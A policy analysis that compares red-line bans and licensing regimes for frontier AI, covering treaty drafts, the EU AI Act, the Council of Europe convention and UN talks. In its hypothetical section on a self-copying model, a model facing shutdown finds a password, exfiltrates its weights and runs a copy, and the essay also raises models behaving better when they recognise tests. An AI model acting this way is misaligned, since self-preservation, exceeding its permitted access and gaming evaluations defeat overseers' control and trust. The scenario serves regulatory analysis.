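Bruun draws useful lessons from how past agreements were drafted, even if the membership figures prove little. One is that a prohibition does not need a precisely defined class of weapons, since states have also banned functions, effects and uses. The laser protocol concerns weapons designed for a particular effect, and the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons bans using them in air attacks on targets among concentrations of civilians. India wants a definition of autonomous weapons before it agrees to rules, while Pakistan and the State of Palestine see autonomy as a capability that armies can add to many weapons. Bruun suggests banning autonomous functions that prevent people from exercising the necessary control over targeting.

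Restrictions can also spell out what IHL requires for a particular weapon. Under IHL, armies must take "feasible precautions" to spare civilians, and Amended Protocol II specifically requires fences, warning signs and clearance. Such detail can create loopholes, however. The incendiary weapons protocol is stricter about weapons dropped from aircraft than about those fired from the ground, although both cause the same burns.

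A SIPRI (2024) report describes an exercise on autonomous weapons in which participants, mostly lawyers, assessed two fictional loitering munitions. Most tolerated one that hunted tanks for two hours without a radio link in an area free of civilians. Most also agreed that an autonomous weapon should not target civilians who had temporarily joined the fighting. Discussing concrete cases thus produced some agreement, but participants still disagreed about whether an autonomous weapon could ever target soldiers, an issue that had divided governments from the start.

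Bruun also argues that states can choose to base rules on concerns beyond international humanitarian law. States restricted anti-personnel mines partly because they considered the mines inhumane. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could be justified on similar grounds, but Bruun cautions that national interests and military usefulness have shaped past agreements more than anything else.

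Bruun also thinks autonomous weapons may require something new. Mines and poison gas are physical things with typical effects, while rules on autonomy would have to govern how people and machines make decisions together. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because the same drum of thiodiglycol can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. But an inspector can measure how much thiodiglycol a factory holds, and can't tell how a drone's software chooses targets by looking at the drone.

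## What would the two tiers contain for frontier AI?

Most proposals for frontier AI combine prohibitions with some form of registration, audit or licence for large models. Those that list specific prohibitions usually ban AI systems that can copy themselves without permission. But the proposals differ on where regulation should begin and where it should become a ban. One draft treaty would ban training runs that another proposal would allow without a training licence.

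Many proposals sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. Governments can also monitor compute, because training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies make.

### Lists of prohibitions

More than 300 prominent people have signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026, but it does not name any red lines.

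The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives examples of red lines without endorsing any of them. One, on how AI is used, would prohibit letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Another, on how AI behaves, would prohibit developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation.

The campaign also suggests that national regulators license and audit advanced AI systems, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance. Its example on children already combines the two tiers. It would stop AI systems from generating sexual abuse material and require developers of child-facing systems to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards.

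Scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere had drawn up a more specific list in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
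- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about crossing the other four lines.

The scientists also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, though they gave no figures. Registration is less restrictive than licensing because developers don't have to wait for permission, but the scientists wanted it to help governments stop dangerous models from spreading. Under their proposal, countries would also have to pass an international audit of their AI rules to gain access to global markets.

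### Proposals with a fuller regulated tier

The campaign group ControlAI describes both tiers in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The group proposes that each country turn its AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models, into a regulator. The regulator would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape its designated environment, or improves other AI systems. It would also prohibit any system without a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. These bans would apply to models of every size.

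Larger projects would also need licences. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure the EU AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk. Data centres and cloud companies would need one if their computers could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is the capacity of about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, which would take roughly three years to reach the training threshold. A third licence would cover applications built on licensed models.

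*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with no fixed list of prohibitions. AI safety institutes would choose a compute threshold and examine every model above it. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure the developer paused. Because any ban would result from a review, a government would not know in advance which models it was agreeing to give up.

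The strictest of these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been illegal under this draft but too small to need ControlAI's training licence.

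A compute limit gets weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is controversial.

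Earlier drafts set different limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a threshold that Scholefield and colleagues give as 10²¹ operations. Tolga Bilge's draft, also in their review, adds a tier between regulation and prohibition, in which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

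The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting in London where 76 experts discussed red lines and how to enforce them. One idea explicitly links red lines to licences. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk and license private certifiers to test models against it, and a developer whose model failed could lose its operating licence. This resembles product safety certification and would spare governments from hiring all the testers themselves. But if developers could choose their certifier, they might choose a lenient one.

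| Proposal | Prohibitions | Trigger for regulation | Who decides | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Examples only, such as unauthorised self-copying | "Advanced" AI systems, with no figure | Governments negotiate the lines; national regulators license | Audits; an international verification body |
| IDAIS, 2024 | Five red lines | Compute or capability thresholds, with no figures | National regulators, following global standards | Proof from developers; international audits of national rules |
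| ControlAI | Superintelligence, escape, AI that improves AI, systems without a safety case | Training above 10²⁵ operations; large data centres; applications of licensed models | A national regulator and its AI Safety Board | Licence applications; chip tracking; checks on cloud customers |
| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | None in advance; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | A compute threshold, still to be set | AI safety institutes | Audits of models, security and management; inspections |
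| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations; some research | Training above 10²² operations | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | Inspectors on site; registers of chips |
| The Future Society, 2026 | Several lists from participants, with no full consensus | Risk levels that governments would set | Governments set limits; certifiers apply them | Tests by licensed certifiers |

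### How licensing would work

Together, these proposals suggest a fairly complete licensing procedure, though none covers every step. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times ControlAI's threshold.

The company would first notify the regulator and apply for a training licence. ControlAI would require a plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut the system down. For the smaller runs that Scher and colleagues would allow, a developer would also have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. Cloud companies could help enforce the rule by refusing to serve developers without a licence, an idea that Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier work.

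Next, under the draft by Scher and colleagues, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training run in writing at the data centre. They would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. The developer could make small changes during training if the technical body had approved them beforehand.

Scholefield and colleagues want public institutes to test the model at agreed intervals, starting while it is still being trained, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. The tests could look for abilities such as hacking, deception and help with weapons. Other auditors would check whether thieves could steal the model and whether the company took its own safety procedures seriously. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for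 mandatory testing.

The regulator would then decide whether the company could release the model. This is the weakest step, because tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. In 2024 Britain's AI safety institute said that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Small changes to the wording of a test can also alter the results. Tests can overstate danger too, because a model that answers difficult biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

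The outcome may therefore depend on whether developers have to prove safety or the regulator has to prove danger. IDAIS wanted developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. If nobody knows how to show that, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, and the licence would work as a ban. If the regulator had to prove danger instead, it would have to approve most models, including some it did not understand.

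The company's duties would continue after release. Under ControlAI's plan, anyone who made the model significantly more capable would need a new decision from the regulator, while other applications would get automatic approval. Participants in the London meeting wanted continuous monitoring and regular outside checks, because a model's behaviour can change in use.

If the company broke a prohibition, the regulator ControlAI proposes could withdraw its licences, delete its systems and seek criminal charges. Withdrawing licences would come too late if the company had already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are public.

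A treaty would also have to reassure each government that others were not secretly training models without a licence. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. A cluster at that limit, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the threshold for the ban. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited.

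### A model that copies itself

Suppose the company's new model is working on a long programming task in a sealed test network. It reads in a message that the evaluators will soon shut it down. It finds a password, copies its weights to a server that stands in for an outside machine, and runs the copy. Nobody told it to do this. The company then retrains the model not to copy itself, and it never does so in the next thousand tests.

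Under a capability threshold, the retraining may not help, because a model that refuses to do something may still be able to do it. The IDAIS statement says that no AI system should be "able to copy" itself without human approval and assistance. The company could not release this model unless it removed that ability. Under the Global Call's example, the company should not have developed the model at all.

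The company could still dispute the test, since a sealed network may be easier to exploit than the internet, where a model would have to pay for a server and avoid detection. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the Global Call's lead organisers, similarly said that a paper had shown self-copying to be possible in principle, but that the systems of the time could not do it at full scale on the internet. If the evaluators had left the password in an obvious place, the company could also argue that humans had helped. A usable threshold would have to specify how realistic the test must be, how much help is allowed and how often the model must succeed.

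A behavioural rule governs what the model does. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, gives the example that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The original model broke that rule, at least if the rule applies inside a test. The retrained model might comply, so the company could sell it if it showed that the good behaviour would last.

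A thousand tests in which a model never tried to copy itself would be weak proof that it never would. Even if real use closely resembled the tests, the true failure rate could be up to about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model that performed a million such tasks a day might try to copy itself about 3,000 times a day. The model might also recognise tests and behave better during them, a problem participants raised in London. Russell and co-authors therefore want developers to give strong guarantees before release and to build in safeguards in case the guarantees fail.

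A licence condition would give the regulator more choice. The regulator might let the company sell the model if a person approved every connection to an outside network, the weights stayed on guarded servers, and an alarm could shut the system down. The company would have to repeat the tests after each update. As long as the company met these conditions, the model could remain legal even though it could still copy itself.

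Not every licensing plan would allow that. ControlAI's bans on "unauthorised replication" and escape would apply even if the company had a licence. The institutes in the treaty by Scholefield and colleagues could accept the safeguards or call for a pause. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the company would already have broken the law by training such a large model, whatever the test showed. With a smaller model, the technical body could have paused the training as soon as the dangerous ability appeared.

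Licensing would dilute an AI red line only if the regulator could license what the red line forbids. A licence that let a company sell a self-copying model would resemble the 1996 landmine protocol, which let armies keep mines under conditions. A licence that required inspectors to check that no model could copy itself would be closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where regulation helps enforce a ban.

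### Are red lines too vague?

Critics of the Global Call object that its examples are topics for regulation rather than red lines. They think a red line should have a recognisable point at which governments take drastic action. But models improve gradually on self-copying tests, and no score clearly separates safe models from dangerous ones. The wording is also loose enough that a campaigner could declare a red line against AI that threatens jobs or spreads misinformation.

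Some supporters of red lines acknowledge that they can be hard to define or agree on. Russell and co-authors say that a ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice helps depends on what the user already knows. The London participants noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would be contentious.

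The campaign's organisers reply that they left the wording open on purpose, because negotiators and scientists should choose it. Governments could agree on the principle first and let a technical body set and update the thresholds. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety, which helps run the campaign, points to aviation. Aviation regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That number is partly arbitrary, but engineers can design to it and inspectors can check compliance.

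A line on self-improvement can be fairly precise, since AI companies have already written some measurable thresholds. The agenda quotes one from OpenAI, under which a model crosses the threshold if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is two years' worth of average progress in one year. But OpenAI's test requires the faster pace to last for several months, so a regulator relying on it alone might learn about a breach long after the model existed. OpenAI also has an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research scientist agent", but that is harder to measure.

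The agenda finds many company thresholds weak or vague, and warns that a company can reinterpret a loose definition to allow its next model. It also warns against drawing lines too early. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, but the agenda concludes that banning models as capable as its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake.

Leaving thresholds to a technical body answers the objection that red lines can never be precise, but it gives that body much of the power over what the treaty prohibits. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the body's director could lower the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore block a permanently stricter limit. A technical body could also weaken a prohibition without changing the treaty. For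 example, it could decide that a model must copy itself in half of its tests, instead of a tenth, before it counts as able to self-replicate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a way to limit that power. Its general ban covers any toxic chemical used as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears in the treaty's lists. An AI treaty could prohibit clear cases from the start, such as releasing a model that has already copied itself to outside servers without permission, and leave only borderline cases to the technical body.

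Licensing needs precise thresholds too, since a regulator has to know which models require a licence and which to refuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier developers. The proposal left governments to build most of what the system would depend on, including threshold definitions, measurement methods and the institutions that would assess models.

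## How have governments treated AI agreements that mix bans with obligations?

The EU and the Council of Europe considered bans and obligations together when negotiating binding AI rules. The EU's AI Act kept both, although governments insisted on exceptions for their police and later postponed many of the obligations. The drafters of the Council of Europe's convention dropped its proposed bans, and so far only the EU has ratified it. At the United Nations, where governments are not negotiating a binding text, most have said little about red lines and even less about licensing.

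### Bans and duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 originally contained eight bans. It prohibits, for example, AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The bans took effect in February 2025. A company that breaks one risks a fine of up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3 per cent for breaking most other rules.

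"High-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, remain legal, but their developers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. If a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, its developer must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

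A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it does not need a license or have to wait for approval. The Commission can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. For most high-risk uses, developers check their own compliance, though outside bodies certify some products, such as many medical devices.

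Both the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention leave national security largely to governments, so neither shows what limits states would accept on military or intelligence uses.

### Exceptions for the police

Live biometric identification uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed banning the police from using it in public places, except to look for victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes.

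The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove all three exceptions, while national governments wanted to keep them. The compromise that December restored them with tighter limits. Police may look for suspects in only 16 types of crime, down from 32 in the proposal, and the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. A judge or independent authority must approve each use. In urgent cases the police can start first, but they must request approval within 24 hours. A government that wants its police to use the technology must pass a national law allowing it.

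Under these rules, police could scan a railway station for a murder suspect but not for a shoplifter. The ban therefore works partly like a licensing system, because a judge can authorize scans that would otherwise be forbidden. Negotiators made the ban weaker than Parliament's version but slightly stricter than the Commission's.

The number of bans doubled from four to eight during the same negotiations. Two of the new bans, on emotion recognition and on scraping facial images from the internet, mostly restrict companies, employers and schools. Governments may accept a ban more easily when it does not take a tool away from their own officials.

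### The dispute over model rules in 2023

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding duties for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no fines at first. They argued that risks come from how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany had young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that hoped to compete with American developers.

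The three governments supported a law that combined prohibitions with rules for risky applications, and they were not trying to remove the bans. But they resisted the part of the regulated tier closest to today's proposals for regulating frontier AI.

France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, but the EU's final AI Act made the duties binding and allowed fines. The act partly met their concerns by applying the strictest duties only to the largest models, letting developers show compliance by following a code of practice, and exempting open-source models from some requirements. All 27 EU governments endorsed the deal in February 2024.

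The voting rule helps to explain this outcome. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the EU's population, but they needed a fourth government to block the law. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, any one of them could have blocked an agreement alone. An outvoted EU member is also bound by the law, whereas a state can decline to join a treaty. The AI Act therefore shows that a majority can make reluctant governments accept rules for AI models, but not that those governments would join a treaty with the same rules.

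### The Digital Omnibus of July 2026

The EU amended the AI Act before most of its duties for high-risk AI had begun. Under the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, duties for uses such as hiring will start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says the amendment did not roll back anything already in force.

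The same amendment added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

Parliament and the national governments each added a ban on "nudification" apps, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission had not proposed one in November 2025. The additions followed a public outcry in January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had altered photographs to make people appear undressed when users asked it to. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's negotiators, calling the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate".

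Cost is one reason the EU delayed the regulated tier while expanding the prohibited one. The high-risk duties affect many ordinary businesses, from recruitment firms to machine makers, and Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists heavier-than-expected compliance costs among the reasons for the amendment. Nudification apps have few reputable defenders, and banning them costs most companies nothing.

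Taylor Wessing cites late technical standards and unclear governance as further reasons for the amendment. A company that has to prove its hiring software is accurate enough needs to know how to measure accuracy and what level is acceptable. The legislators wanted the standards and guidelines finished before the duties began, so the delay does not necessarily mean that governments had turned against the duties.

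They also did not postpone the rules for the most advanced models. DWF's *What's changing next?* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities were due to begin enforcing the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The amendment also strengthened the AI Office's powers. If governments had been retreating from regulation in general, they would probably have weakened these rules too.

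The amendment shows that legislators can separate the bans from the safety duties even after adopting them as a package. A government that accepts AI bans mainly because safety duties come with them cannot be sure that both will take effect on time. An international agreement could reduce this risk by making both take effect on the same day, although a delay in one would then delay the other.

Even the new bans may need some regulation to work. An app that advertises undressing people in photos is an easy case. A general image generator is harder, because its developer sells it for other purposes but users may still get it to produce such pictures. Somebody will probably have to judge whether the developer did enough to prevent this.

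The nudification bans are weak evidence about red lines for frontier AI because they target a use with identifiable victims and little commercial value. A ban on developing models that can copy themselves could stop the largest AI companies from releasing their main products, so it would probably meet far more resistance.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. In December 2021 its preparatory committee on AI recommended that a future treaty provide for bans or moratoriums on AI uses with unacceptable risks. The committee drew attention to biometric mass surveillance and to social scoring that decides who can get essential services.

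The convention that states adopted in May 2024 requires each party only to "assess the need for a moratorium or a ban" on uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban on social scoring and deciding against it. The campaigners' article *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* therefore overstates the convention by describing it as including a moratorium.

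The agreement kept more of the obligations than of the bans. Parties must assess the risks of AI systems, protect privacy and equality, and give people ways to challenge harmful decisions. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf.

For other companies, governments can either apply the convention's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. This compromise followed a dispute in which the United States reportedly wanted the convention to cover only public bodies unless a government chose to go further.

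Three parties or signatories have declared how they will treat private companies, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the main chapters to them, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The treaty can therefore require much more of a private AI developer in Norway than of one in Ukraine.

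All 46 Council of Europe member states and the EU took part in drafting the convention, along with 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to Data Phoenix's *Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety treaty*. China and India did not take part. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

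The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the convention. It did so in May 2026, after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention will enter into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU counts towards the five but not the three.

Negotiators had weakened both tiers, and the resulting agreement attracted signatures but hardly any binding commitments. Weaker bans may have made signing easier for some governments, although nobody knows which would have signed a stricter text. A two-year wait for ratifications is also not unusual. The United States is a special case because it signed in September 2024 under President Biden, and the Trump administration has since rejected global AI regulation.

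### Red lines at the UN Dialogue

In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities (IISD, 2026).

The conclusions left out red lines. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement, none of which mentions bans or licences: AI could help development but carries risks; countries have very unequal access to computing power and skills; AI must respect human rights and protect children; and no government or company can govern AI alone.

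The omission does not prove that governments opposed red lines, because delegates gave short speeches and the organisers cut off their microphones when time ran out. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcript shows that some came close to proposing a prohibition. Eswatini's prime minister said that AI systems must not determine their own growth path outside clear human authority, which resembles a red line on self-improvement. The prime minister also called voluntary principles insufficient and asked for rules that could be audited and enforced across borders.

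Luxembourg's prime minister was prepared to support binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fell short, and gave military AI as an example. Spain pointed to the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes. On the second day, Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work on a study for a global AI treaty that would respect "national policy priorities".

Governments have endorsed prohibitions in non-binding texts. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which its member states adopted unanimously, opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China was among those members, and supporting the recommendation did not require its authorities to stop their extensive use of facial recognition.

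In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They attached no inspections, testing or licensing, so rivals can sometimes accept a red line without a regulated tier. But it was a political statement, and neither government was known to want AI to make that decision.

The 2024 AI summit in Seoul blurred the distinction between the tiers. Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including the United States and India, signed a statement committing to identify risk thresholds that frontier AI should not cross without effective mitigation. A dangerous capability could be acceptable with strong enough safeguards, so the thresholds are more like licence conditions than prohibitions. China did not sign the statement.

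### Licensing and other obligations

The United States took the clearest position on obligations at the Dialogue. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* transcript, the US representative calls voluntary cooperation between government and industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to meet challenges without stifling innovation, a position that rules out mandatory licensing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected global governance of AI altogether at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February.

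The Trump administration accepts some AI prohibitions at home. In 2025 the president signed a law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Texas also bans some uses of AI, such as producing unlawful deepfakes. The administration seems to object to international rules and prior controls on developers more than to bans on particular harms.

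China already has something close to domestic licensing, since companies must show that their generative AI will not produce prohibited content before offering it to the public. This system protects political control as well as safety, so it is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept outside inspectors for dangerous capabilities. At the Dialogue, China's industry minister supported ethics reviews and global standards based on broad consensus, but proposed neither red lines nor an international licence.

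Zambia read out a statement for a group of states promoting AI capacity-building, which China also supports. The group said that developers should obey the laws of every country where people use their technology. It also claimed that all countries have an equal right to design and develop AI. Obeying each country's laws fits well with national licences, but an equal right to develop AI would be hard to reconcile with an international body that could refuse permission to train a model.

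India's minister endorsed human oversight and preventing misuse but named no red line. The minister was cautious about obligations, describing India's aim as inclusive growth "without stifling innovation" and asking the world to close gaps in capacity first. The declaration from India's own summit in February was voluntary and also drew no red lines, though dozens of governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its call for secure and trustworthy AI. After the summit, the campaign group Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void", as it recalled in *Drawing the Line* (2026).

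EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the text of the EU's speech, says that European legislation intervenes only where a risk is "too high or unacceptable". That describes the two tiers of the AI Act, but the EU did not ask others to copy its law, and its speech proposed neither global bans nor global licensing. The Netherlands said it did not want one rulebook for the world.

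Developing countries mostly wanted help before they took on duties. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China jointly called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for funding, technology and training. Indonesia summed up its position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi complained that small countries had fewer resources than others but had to meet the same high standards, and so had to choose between unacceptable risks and being left behind.

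These governments seem to object to rules for AI that hospitals, schools and ministries use, which their own officials would have to enforce. They may not have been objecting to rules for frontier developers. Few of them have a company that could train a frontier model, so a licence for the largest training runs would place little direct burden on their own industries.

Some governments suggested ways to build a regulated tier without a common licence. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* transcript, Costa Rica's minister proposed shared terms, comparable risk classes and compatible incident reports before the next Dialogue in May 2027. Countries could then work towards recognising each other's tests and certificates, so that a developer might have a model tested once and use the results in several markets. Japan preferred to build on the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct for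 AI developers.

| Government or group | Position on prohibitions | Position on licensing and other duties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Bans some harmful uses at home; rejects global AI regulation | Voluntary cooperation with industry |
| China | Proposed no red lines at the Dialogue; accepted human control of nuclear decisions in 2024 | Checks generative AI before release at home; wants global standards by consensus |
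| India | Wants to prevent misuse, but named no red lines | Wants capacity first and rules that do not stifle innovation |
| EU | Ten bans in its own law; proposed no global bans at the Dialogue | Binding duties for advanced models, but no licence; proposed no global version |
| Group of 77 | Proposed no red lines in its speech; individual members such as Eswatini went further | Wants funding, technology and training |

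### Statements since the Dialogue

Governments disagreed more that autumn. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the two presidents' contrasting positions on 19 November. Xi's call left open whether China would accept a ban, a licence or only an exchange of information.

Several American allies were more willing to regulate. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Canada also published, describes the risks of frontier models as inherently global and beyond the control of any single state or company. It appears to be the initiative Stanciuc reported, whose supporters wanted mandatory testing. Mandatory testing would be a binding obligation, but it would not by itself require developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model.

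Later in November, a summit on AI safety in Barbados addressed both the concerns of developing countries and concerns about frontier AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and asked for shared regional pools of AI chips. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

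The summit's final document focused on investment in the Global South. Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework with independent oversight within a year. The Global Call had wanted an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, so governments would miss that deadline by almost a year even on Guterres's timetable.

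## Would licensing duties raise or lower the price of AI red lines?

Licensing would probably make governments less willing to accept AI red lines, unless it gave them something worth more than the added duties. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, regulation made a treaty easier to accept because states could keep weapons that a full ban would have taken away. A narrow AI red line takes little away from states, so licensing would mostly add to their obligations. The main reason licensing might instead increase support is that inspections could assure each government that its rivals were complying.

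### Demanding treaties and wide membership

Political scientists call a treaty "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that governments keep most of their treaty promises because they mostly sign shallow treaties, which require little change in their behavior.

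Their model of a tariff agreement shows why deep agreements are hard to sustain. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. They can keep to a 5 per cent cut if each would respond to cheating by suspending the agreement for two periods. Larger cuts make cheating more tempting, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A deeper treaty therefore needs stronger enforcement, which may put some governments off.

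Negotiators can keep those governments in a treaty by asking for less. Downs and colleagues cite a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, which won consensus after negotiators removed any meaningful limits on dumping. Pollution then increased. They observed that agreements with many members tend to demand little, but they did not know whether a treaty had to demand less in order to include more states.

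Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argued that states face this trade-off only when every member must adopt the same policy. Suppose three states share a body of water, and only two care much about keeping it clean. A looser limit for the third state alone could bring it into an agreement and leave all three better off. Letting the other two pollute more as well would do nothing to win it over.

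In a five-state version, the states produce 6 units of pollution without a treaty. The total falls to about 3.5 if the four cleaner states make a treaty among themselves, and to about 2.2 if the dirtiest state also joins with a looser limit of its own. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer fits this pattern because its members did not all have to reach the same level of emissions. Euro members, however, share a single money supply, and European governments did discuss going ahead without some countries.

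The model makes the generous assumption that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts it. In the five-state example, the dirtiest state would prefer to stay outside while the others cleaned up. A government outside an AI treaty could do the same, benefiting from a somewhat safer world while its own companies carried on as before.

A red line forbids the same thing to every member, but licensing duties can vary. A country without frontier developers might only have to report large data centres, while the United States would need a full licensing authority. Gilligan's argument therefore suggests that negotiators could adjust the regulated tier to suit each state more easily than the prohibited one. They could not adjust it very far, however, because AI companies can move to the country with the lightest duties.

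The best statistical evidence comes from environmental treaties. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues compared 211 of these treaties to see which features were associated with more ratifications.

| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific obligations | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
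| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer |
| A way to settle disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance open to all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

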